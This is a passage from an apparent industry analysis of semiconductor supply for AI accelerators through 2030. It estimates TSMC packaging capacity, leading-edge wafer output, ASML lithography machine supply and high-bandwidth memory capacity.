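This is still much quicker than building a leading-edge chip factory. Packaging can also use buildings designed for something else. TSMC bought a plant in Tainan from Innolux, a display panel maker, and in December 2024 it planned to start small-scale packaging there within about a year, according to *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

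### Capacity so far and reported plans

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the press. They are monthly rates at the end of each year.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | About 160% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | About 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 130,000 | About 86% |
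| 2027 (plan) | At least 200,000 | At least 54% |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | At most 30% |

Epoch AI collected the figures for 2023 to 2025. Those for 2026 and 2027 come from equipment makers and were reported by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, which 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) summarised in Chinese. The 2028 figure is the weakest because it rests on one Taiwanese news report, which AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarised with the help of AI. It may also be too low, because some in the market hope that TSMC will reach 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027.

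TSMC's published growth rate provides a check on the press reports for 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* puts the rate at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, while the Taipei Times puts it at 90%. Over five years, those rates multiply capacity by about 19 and 25. If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it must have had roughly 8,000 to 11,000 in 2022. That fits well with 13,000 to 16,000 at the end of 2023, so the growth rate supports the press reports.

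Forecasts have also tended to be too low. In December 2024 the Taiwanese press expected 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC later planned 110,000, and by July 2026 equipment makers expected more than 130,000. Packaging lines take much less time to build than chip factories, so TSMC was able to raise the expected total by almost half within two years. It could cut its plans for 2028 just as quickly if demand weakened.

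### Ten times the wafers, or ten times the computing power

When TSMC packaged the accelerators shipped in 2025, its packaging capacity averaged about 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. Ten times that is 500,000 a month, or 6 million a year. The reported plan for 2028 would reach 52% of that tenfold level.

The rest would be hard to add by 2030. TSMC would need to average 500,000 wafers a month that year. To get there from 260,000 at the end of 2028, capacity would have to grow about 50% a year for two years. It has grown faster than that every year since 2023, but from a much smaller base. TSMC would have to add more than 300,000 wafers a month in two years, compared with about 60,000 in 2026.

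As with logic wafers, ten times the computing power is a much easier target. The next table shows the average capacity needed in 2030 to supply ten times as many H100e as in 2025.

| Yearly gain in H100e per CoWoS wafer | CoWoS wafers a month needed in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 500,000 |
| 12% | 284,000 |
| 15% | 249,000 |
| 25% | 164,000 |

Nvidia's computing power per logic die has recently risen 12% a year. If computing power per CoWoS wafer rose at the same rate, the 2028 plan would fall only slightly short of the 2030 requirement, and at 15% a year the plan would be enough.

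Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. CoWoS does not need the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips and cost more than $150 million each, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). In July TSMC assigned 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Suppose the full $13 billion went to CoWoS and paid only for the 70,000 wafers a month that TSMC plans to add in 2027. At that price, going from 130,000 to 500,000 a month would cost about $70 billion, or some $17 billion a year for four years. The real cost is probably lower, since some of the $13 billion pays for other things. TSMC's cash reserves could cover it.

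TSMC also has less reason to be cautious about expanding packaging than about building chip factories. An idle packaging line costs it less than an idle factory, and a shortage of packaging can stop it from selling wafers, which earn higher margins than packaging does.

### Larger interposers

The gain in computing power per CoWoS wafer depends partly on package size. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle, about 26 by 33 millimetres, is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. The largest CoWoS interposers in volume production in 2026 cover 5.5 reticles and hold up to 12 HBM stacks. TSMC aims to offer 14 reticles and 24 stacks by 2029, according to the Taipei Times. TrendForce gives a slightly faster schedule, with 14 reticles and 20 stacks in 2028 and a larger version with 24 stacks in 2029. 张 reports that TSMC was still developing the nine-reticle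 and 14-reticle versions in October.

A 14-reticle package would hold around ten compute dies, five times as many as a B300. Dies in the same package can exchange data much faster than dies in separate ones, which helps with models too large for a single chip. But larger packages don't reduce the number of CoWoS wafers needed, and may well increase it.

Larger interposers generally waste more of each wafer because interposers are rectangular and wafers are round. About ten interposers of 5.5 reticles fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, covering 55 reticles in total. An interposer of 14 reticles might measure 100 by 120 millimetres, and only three of those fit, covering 42 reticles. Four could fit if they were long and narrow. These counts ignore the gaps needed for cutting.

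If every accelerator in 2030 had a 14-reticle interposer of this shape, each wafer would have about a quarter less usable area. With a 12% yearly gain per die, the requirement would rise from 284,000 to about 370,000 wafers a month. Many accelerators will be smaller, so this is close to a worst case.

Larger packages also make each failure more expensive, because a failure at 14 reticles would destroy around ten compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If faults occurred at random and at the same rate per unit of area, a yield of 98% at 5.5 reticles would fall to 95% at 14. TSMC's engineers may do better than this, as they did with earlier sizes, but a new size is likely to start with a lower yield.

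TSMC is developing an even larger format, called system-on-wafer, with more than 40 reticles and up to 64 HBM stacks. Each would take up a whole wafer.

### Square panels

TSMC's Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate (CoPoS) process is meant to reduce the wasted space by replacing the round wafer with a square panel. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC has settled on panels of 310 by 310 millimetres. Such a panel has only 36% more area than a wafer but fits six interposers of 100 by 120 millimetres instead of three.

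TrendForce expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. A new process takes time to reach high volume, so panels could increase output substantially in 2029 and 2030 but won't ease the current shortage. The schedule could slip, because large panels tend to warp as they heat and cool, which makes it hard to place dies accurately. Glass substrates, which TSMC is expected to turn to next, are unlikely to reach commercial scale until after 2030.

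### Outside packagers and Intel

Other companies can supply some of the capacity that TSMC lacks. ASE and Amkor, which specialise in packaging and testing other companies' chips, are expanding their CoWoS-type lines. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, is doing the same.

Investors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected outside packagers to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. With TSMC's own 120,000 to 140,000, the industry's total would approach 200,000. If outside packagers stayed the same size relative to TSMC, they would raise the 2028 total from 260,000 to about 370,000. That is almost three quarters of the 500,000 needed for ten times the wafers, and enough for ten times the computing power even in the near-worst case above. This comparison slightly overstates the industry's progress, because the 2025 baseline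 covers only TSMC's lines.

Intel offers a different method, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), which replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies. The size of a package therefore no longer depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer. According to TechPowerUp, Intel planned packages of 120 by 120 millimetres with up to 12 HBM stacks from 2026, and 120 by 180 millimetres with more than 24 stacks by 2028.

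Those sizes appeal to cloud companies that design their own accelerators. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported in November that some were considering moving from CoWoS to EMIB because their packages were growing so large. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) lists as possible users a future Google TPU, Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Feynman, a GPU planned for later in the decade. But TrendForce has also named Feynman as the likely first chip to use TSMC's panels. Nvidia may be testing both technologies, and neither report is evidence of a firm order.

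In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that Intel's technology "looks good" and hoped that Intel could produce it in volume, since more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Wei also warned that adopting a new technology "is not like buying a bottle of milk from 7-Eleven". TrendForce still expected CoWoS-L to be the main way of packaging AI chips through 2028, according to a September summary on I-Connect007. Intel's EMIB is therefore more likely to add to CoWoS by 2030 than to replace it.

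### Whether packaging still limits output

In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still scarce. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described plans to raise prices, which TSMC had not confirmed.

A 20% price rise would do little to reduce demand. A CoWoS wafer costs about $10,000, and a package with a 5.5-reticle interposer uses about $1,000 of that, so the rise would add about $200 per package. Nvidia sells a B300 for around $43,000. Designers would pay far more than $200 for an extra package, so only new capacity can end the shortage.

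Wafers were probably scarcer than packaging capacity, however. In June investors put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. In July an analyst suggested a gap of 30% to 50% for chips at 3 nm and below. Both estimates are rough, but they fit SemiAnalysis's view that packaging was becoming less of a problem.

Shortages of wafers and packaging can also affect different companies. Nvidia had booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026-27 (Chen and Chen, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). Amazon has recently obtained more 3 nm wafers for its own accelerators and needs packaging to match. A designer in that position could have finished dies and nowhere to package them, even if the industry overall had more trouble getting wafers. This may be why so much of the interest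 in EMIB comes from cloud companies.

TrendForce expects the severe shortage to ease by 2027, when TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60%. After that, TSMC will have little reason to add packaging lines faster than it can make wafers to fill them, so the number of packages in 2030 will probably depend on the supply of leading-edge wafers and memory.

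## Leading-edge wafers and lithography machines: what ten times the output would take

Making ten times as many accelerator wafers as in 2025 would take more leading-edge capacity than the world had that year. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC and its rivals made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in the period when 2025's accelerators were in production. The four largest accelerator designers used about 12% of them, or roughly 0.4 million, so ten times as many would be about 4 million a year.

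Epoch estimates the number of wafers by dividing the revenue that TSMC reports for each node by an estimated price per wafer, then adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. The result fits what is known about the chips. The industry sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, so each of the 0.4 million wafers provided about 32 H100e, which is between the figures for a wafer of H100s (about 28) and a wafer of B300 dies (about 35).

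If the target is ten times the computing power, better chips reduce the number of wafers needed. If H100e per wafer rose 15% a year, the requirement in 2030 would be 2 million wafers instead of 4 million. At 25% a year, it would be 1.3 million.

The first 3 nm accelerators are mixed evidence for gains of that size. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of phone makers' 3 nm (N3) wafers could supply either 1.5 million TPUv7s or 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Phone makers are due 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, so a quarter is about 109,000, and the TPUs work out at about 32 H100e per wafer, no better than the 2025 average.

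Rubin is harder to judge. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that it is roughly five times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, which also gives about 32 H100e per wafer. But Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for lower precision, so its gain at 8 bits is probably larger. The estimate of 0.7 million GPUs may also allow for the other N3 chips in Nvidia's racks.

### Who gets the 3 nm wafers

SemiAnalysis's figures for AI's share of N3 output, just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. They aren't directly comparable with Epoch's 12%, which covers only accelerators, across all nodes from 3 to 5 nm.

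The phone makers' allocation of 437,000 wafers allows a rough estimate of N3 output. Those wafers have to come from the roughly 40% that AI doesn't take, so total output in 2026 must be at least 1.1 million wafers, of which AI gets at least 0.6 million. If output stayed the same in 2027, AI's 86% share would be more than 0.9 million, almost half the 2 million needed with a 15% yearly gain. That would be over twice as many wafers as accelerators took from all nodes in 2025, although some would go to other chips in the servers.

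TSMC is already getting as much as it can from these lines. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 to run at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC is moving some processing steps to other factories.

Nvidia gets most of these wafers. In a March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have over 70% of N3 capacity by 2027. Dylan Patel explained that Nvidia had placed non-cancellable orders much earlier than Google or Amazon had. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

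Patel also thinks TSMC prioritizes steady markets over fast-growing ones. He thinks it would rather make Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose server processor, than Amazon's Trainium accelerators, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be more stable. If that is right, accelerator designers can't get every wafer they are willing to pay for, and AI's share will rise more slowly than prices alone would suggest.

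Patel goes further and says there is no more phone and PC capacity to shift to AI. This seems too strong, even on SemiAnalysis's own figures, because consumer products still take much of N3 in 2026 and are moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm process, N2. Accelerators will follow them to N2, which AMD's MI400 already uses for its compute dies. Their designers will then be able to outbid phone makers for N2 wafers, as they did for N3.

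### TSMC's new factories

Lee reports that TSMC expects its capacity for N2 and its successor, A16, to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Capacity would nearly triple in those two years, but from a low base, because N2 is a young node.

In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested 150,000 wafers a month for N3 and eventually a similar number for N2, though he said he did not know the exact numbers. At that rate, N2 would produce 1.8 million wafers a year. If AI took 60% of them, the same share it takes of N3 in 2026, it would get 1.1 million. Adding 0.9 million from N3 gives 2 million, which is enough for ten times the computing power if H100e per wafer rises 15% a year, but only half the number needed for ten times the wafers.

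TSMC planned to build nine phases, or sections of factories, in 2026. By October it had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张. Both totals include packaging plants, so they overstate the number of new wafer factories.

Most of the new leading-edge capacity will be in Taiwan, but Arizona is becoming more important. The first factory there is in production, and TSMC expected the state's output to rise 1.8-fold in 2026. Its second factory should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. A third is under construction, and Lee reported in May that work on a fourth would begin in 2026. TSMC also now plans to make 3 nm chips at its second factory in Japan. Its German factory won't add capacity for accelerators, because it will make chips at 12 nm and above.

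TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the node that follows A16, in 2028. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, expects it to become a larger node than N2. A14 could supply accelerators by 2030, but new nodes usually take a year or more to reach high volume.

### Why a factory takes three to five years

The stages of building a chip factory must be done in order. The building and its cleanroom come first and take two to three years, according to Patel, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

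Installing the equipment is slow too. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. It assembles each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart and flies it to the customer on several planes. Engineers then rebuild and test it on site, and the whole process takes many months.

Finally, TSMC has to raise the yield. A 3 nm wafer goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of lithography, in which a machine shines light through a stencil to print one layer of the circuit. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Engineers change a step, wait weeks for the finished wafers, test them and try again.

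The second Arizona factory shows how long the later stages take. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the building in the second half of 2026. Even on its accelerated schedule, it expects volume production about a year later, and full production will take longer.

TSMC can sometimes move faster. Its extra N3 factory in Tainan is due to start production less than two years after TSMC announced it, though the company had probably begun preparing the site earlier.

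### The argument that EUV machines set the limit

Even with enough factories, TSMC could run short of machines to put in them. Patel argues that by 2028 or 2029, the main limit on AI computing power will be ASML's output of EUV lithography machines, because they are the hardest part of the supply chain to expand.

Patel starts with the machines needed each year to make enough Rubin GPUs for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity:

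- The logic chips need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Each passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes.
- Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- One machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

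Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML could make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. If all 700 were used only for AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

This is a high ceiling on AI growth. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts would use 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, about 27 times as many as accelerators used in 2025. Patel is concerned that AI companies collectively want much more than a tenfold increase. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, which alone would occupy about a quarter of the machines.

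ASML can't expand quickly because so few people can make the parts. The light source hits tiny droplets of tin with a laser, three times each, to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. About 18 extremely precise mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss, then direct the light. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them. The stages that hold the wafer and the stencil accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet must be accurate to within about a nanometre. Around 10,000 suppliers contribute to the machine, and Patel thinks most of them expect AI demand to grow less than AI companies do.

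Money is less of an obstacle. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times as much for the machines without greatly increasing the total cost, but training more mirror makers would still take time.

### What ASML plans to make

ASML's expansion plans could take it past 100 EUV machines a year in 2028, about two years earlier than Patel forecast. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 and then 110.

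ASML has since said this won't be enough. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to increase capacity by more than 30% in 2028, and that some customers have asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

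Recent growth also suggests that ASML can expand faster than Patel's account implies. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of ASML's July investor call, says shipments of these machines were on course to rise by more than 45% in 2026. ASML must therefore have shipped about 45 in 2025, so reaching 110 in 2028 would be a 2.4-fold increase in three years. But the 2028 figure is still only a plan under study, and a delay at a single supplier could hold up the whole machine.

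Machines that ASML ships in 2030 will mostly arrive too late to make chips for that year. If chipmakers had about 275 machines at the start of 2026, and ASML delivers 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027, and 110 in each of the next two years, they will have about 645 by the end of 2029. The next table shows how many machines a tenfold increase in computing power would occupy, using Patel's ratio of 3.5 machines to 55,000 logic wafers, which includes the machines needed for memory.

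| Yearly gain in H100e per wafer | Accelerator wafers needed in 2030 | EUV machines needed | Share of 645 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 255 | 39% |
| 12% | 2.3 million | 144 | 22% |
| 15% | 2 million | 127 | 20% |
| 25% | 1.3 million | 83 | 13% |

EUV machines therefore don't rule out a tenfold increase, even if chips don't improve. The shares in the lower rows are somewhat optimistic, because better chips may need more memory and newer nodes may need more EUV passes per wafer, but they are low enough to leave room for both.

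Accelerator makers would still face competition for the machines. By the same ratio, the accelerators made in 2025 needed about 25 EUV machines. Getting to 127 would take about 100 more, or over a quarter of the 370 that ASML would deliver from 2026 to 2029. Getting to 255 would take over 60% of those deliveries, unless phone and PC makers gave up some of their older machines. Memory makers also need EUV machines for ordinary memory. In July ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic.

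About 50 of the roughly 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer don't use EUV, so chipmakers also need older deep-ultraviolet machines to print them. ASML plans to expand its output of the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines at the same rate, from about 130 in 2026.

### How fast the machines work

The weakest number in Patel's calculation is the rate of 75 wafers an hour per machine. A reader on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, questioned it in a discussion of the article by Chiam and colleagues. ASML specifies roughly 165 to 220 wafers an hour for two recent models, two to three times Patel's figure. At those speeds, the same 700 machines could supply 400 to 500 gigawatts a year instead of 200.

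But ASML measures those speeds at a fixed dose of light. The reader wondered whether TSMC uses about twice that dose, which would make each exposure slower. Many machines in use are also older and slower than the models in the specifications.

A rough check supports a throughput well below the specifications. At 20 passes each, the 3.35 million leading-edge wafers in Epoch's 2025 estimate would have used 67 million passes. At 75 wafers an hour, 250 machines can make about 148 million passes a year, which leaves just over half for memory, research and other chips. At 200 an hour, they could make almost 400 million, and leading-edge logic would have used only a sixth of them. Chipmakers would probably not be so desperate for more machines if they had that much spare capacity.

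Lithography throughput should rise by 2030. Patel says ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, but left such improvements out of the calculation for simplicity. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Evertiq reports that ASML's service and upgrade revenue reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with strong demand for upgrades that raise productivity. These upgrades are especially useful to TSMC now because they need no new cleanroom space.

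### Older production lines

If leading-edge wafers run short, designers could make accelerators on older nodes. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is about a third as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as a first-generation Blackwell GPU, and that part of the difference comes from Blackwell's better design. New chips made on 7 nm lines might therefore be worth having.

Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if computing power becomes valuable enough, but expects performance to be much worse than rated speeds suggest. Smaller transistors fit more computing into each chip, so less data has to cross the slow links between chips. Patel says Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast as Hopper when serving some large models, although its rated speed is only two or three times as high.

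That example partly supports the other side, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same family of 5 nm processes. Most of the improvement came from networking and system design, not smaller transistors. Such improvements may not all work at 7 nm, but at least the 5 nm lines should remain useful for accelerators after Nvidia's newest chips move to 3 nm.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China with processes close to TSMC's. Together, TSMC's rivals make about 10% of the world's advanced wafers, or roughly 0.3 million in 2025. Even if they tripled their output by 2030 and used all of it for accelerators, they would supply about 1 million wafers, half the 2 million needed with a 15% yearly gain. They are unlikely to do either, since Intel mainly makes its own processors and Samsung makes phone chips.

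ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is making some of its Panther Lake PC processors in high volume with High-NA EUV machines, a newer type that can print finer patterns. Yields match those from standard machines. But Intel uses the new machines for only some layers, and success with its own PC processors is limited evidence that it could make large accelerator dies for an outside customer. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA until 2030, and Wei denies that adopting it later puts the company at a disadvantage.

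*TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the shortage was pushing orders towards other foundries. So far, though, TSMC seems to have lost little of its power over customers. After the company's October results, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who said TSMC was becoming more open about using that power.

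Rivals could help more by taking over other work from TSMC. Patel says Apple is talking to other manufacturers because AI customers are squeezing it out. If Apple moved some of its simpler chips to Intel or Samsung, TSMC could use the freed wafers for accelerators, and Nvidia and Google wouldn't have to redesign anything. This would work only for chips made on lines that can also make accelerators.

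Samsung and Intel also buy their EUV machines from ASML, so every machine they get is one TSMC can't have. They can still raise the world's output if they have cleanrooms ready for new machines while TSMC is waiting for its own cleanrooms to be finished.

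## High-bandwidth memory: what ten times the output would take

Every leading accelerator that TSMC packages needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC does not make. If future accelerators have the same ratio of memory to speed as Nvidia's B300, ten times the computing power of 2025 would take about 90% of the wafers the world now uses for all computer memory. Memory makers could probably supply that by 2030 if they double their total capacity, but HBM would then take almost half of it, leaving less for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

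### How memory makers build HBM

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Making billions of these capacitors takes different processes from making logic chips, so TSMC can't simply switch a production line from logic to DRAM.

The memory maker builds DRAM dies on a wafer. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each die, fills them with copper, and grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows through. By then the die is thinner than most human hairs. The maker stacks 8, 12 or 16 of these dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the accelerator. The copper columns line up to form vertical wires through the whole stack. TSMC then places the finished stack beside the accelerator's logic die.

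One bad die can ruin a stack. If each die had a 99% chance of surviving the stacking process, 89% of 12-die stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-die stacks.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM for the leading accelerators. TSMC makes base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, the newest generation, but it can't supply the memory dies above them. Micron makes both kinds of die itself, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). SK Hynix has led the market, but Samsung could overtake it in 2027, according to Chen's *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (2026).

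Designers are also asking for faster memory, which is harder to make. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that all three makers struggled to reach Nvidia's target speed for HBM4 with acceptable yields, and that Micron was behind the other two. By June, Micron was shipping HBM4 in high volume to its main customer (Micron, 2026).

### The size of the market

Micron valued the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the four largest accelerator designers' share of that market rose from 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the last quarter. HBM was their largest component cost, at $31.5 billion out of $52.1 billion.

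The four designers can't repeat all of this growth. Their spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold in 2025, while the market only doubled. The difference came from their larger share of the market, helped by US export controls that cut off many Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. The four now buy nearly all HBM, so their supply can grow only as fast as total output.

Micron's forecasts for the HBM market have risen quickly. In December 2024 it expected sales to pass $100 billion by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Micron wants a bigger slice of the $100 billion HBM market*. A year later it brought that date forward to 2028. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron brought it forward again in June 2026, to 2027, although The Next Web (2026) still gave 2028 when covering the same results.

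These forecasts don't include a figure for 2026, but two rough calculations give nearly $60 billion. Growth at a constant rate from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2027 would put 2026 at $59 billion. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, which would be worth $58 billion at TrendForce's average price of $1.67 per gigabit.

TrendForce expects that price to rise 122% in 2027, to $3.70 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At that price, the amount of HBM sold in 2026 would cost about $130 billion. Sales could reach ten times their 2025 value with less than three times as much memory as was sold in 2026, so revenue is a poor guide to whether output is on course to grow tenfold.

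### The trade with ordinary memory

Memory makers use the same wafers for HBM and DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4 and higher still with its successor, HBM4E. The vertical wires take up space on each die, and makers lose more dies during stacking. Micron also gives a ratio of three to one and expects it to rise with each generation.

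*三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) cites Samsung executive Kim Taewoo, who put HBM's share of the world's DRAM wafers at about 20% in 2026 and nearly 30% in 2027. If total capacity stayed the same, ordinary DRAM would lose about an eighth of its wafers. 卜 suggests the loss could be two or three times larger because HBM needs more area per bit, but Kim's shares are already measured in wafers, so this counts the extra area twice.

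The squeeze adds to a severe shortage. 龙's *AI存储税* cites TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as it was in mid-2025. HBM is only one cause of the shortage, because ordinary servers also need more memory.

Higher prices reduce demand for phones and PCs, which frees some wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would make only about 9 billion gigabits of HBM, or a quarter of that demand. They expected shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, which would free even less.

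Memory makers also need a reason to convert those wafers. HBM used to have much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but by March 2026 ordinary DRAM's margins were about as high or higher. The price rises expected in 2027 should restore some of the incentive. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a rise of 8% to 31% for ordinary DRAM over 2027, compared with the 122% expected for HBM.

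Accelerator designers can afford to pay more. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits, which would cost about $3,800 at the 2026 price and $8,500 at the 2027 price. The increase is about 11% of the $43,000 that Nvidia charges for the chip.

The total cost of memory is a bigger problem for cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 50%. On those figures, the money left for everything else would fall by about 9%. Accelerator purchases could hardly grow rapidly on that budget, so cloud companies will either spend more than TrendForce expects or find ways to use less memory.

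### Ten times the memory

HBM uses about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers, so making ten times as much HBM would take about twice today's total DRAM wafer capacity. If HBM's wafer area per bit rose from three times that of ordinary DRAM to four times, it would take about 2.7 times today's capacity.

The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026. At three times the area per bit, HBM would take about 22% of DRAM wafers, which is close to Kim's 20% and supports the starting point.

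Ten times the 2025 output is a smaller target. If the price per gigabit was about the same in 2025 as in 2026, makers sold about 21 billion gigabits in 2025. Making ten times that would take 120% to 160% of today's DRAM wafers.

Total DRAM capacity will also grow. Micron expected the industry to ship 20% to 25% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. Growth of 19% a year would double capacity by 2030. Making ten times as much HBM as in 2025 would then take 60% to 80% of that capacity, and making ten times as much as in 2026 would take all of it or more.

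### Memory per unit of computing power

The amount of memory needed for ten times the computing power depends on how much designers put in each accelerator. The table below compares four of Nvidia's chips. Rubin's speed is Dylan Patel's estimate for 16-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit speed is probably higher.

| Chip | HBM (gigabytes) | H100e | Gigabytes per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
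| H200 | 141 | 1 | 141 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.5 | 115 |
| Rubin | 288 | At least 5 | At most 58 |

Memory capacity grew faster than computing power from the H100 to the B300. Rubin reverses that trend, with the same amount of memory as the B300 and at least twice the computing power.

The change may not last. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to have about four times as much memory as Rubin. If it is twice as fast as Rubin, its memory per H100e will return to the B300's level. Other designers are adding memory too. Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of eight memory dies to stacks of 12, and AMD's MI400 has 50% more memory than its MI350.

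Ten times the 2025 output of computing power would be 130 million H100e a year. The next table shows how much HBM that would require. The last two columns assume that HBM needs four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM.

| Gigabytes per H100e | HBM needed, compared with 2026 | Share of today's DRAM wafers | Share in 2030 if capacity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (Rubin) | 1.7 times | 46% | 23% |
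| 115 (B300) | 3.4 times | 91% | 46% |
| 230 (twice the B300) | 6.8 times | 182% | 91% |

These figures are somewhat low because they leave out failed packages and stocks of unfinished chips. The same method gives about 30 billion gigabits for the 33 million H100e that designers might sell in 2026, compared with actual demand of about 35 billion. The gap was probably larger in 2025, when a lot of memory went into chips that Nvidia had not yet sold, including about 700,000 H200s according to a report cited by Epoch AI.

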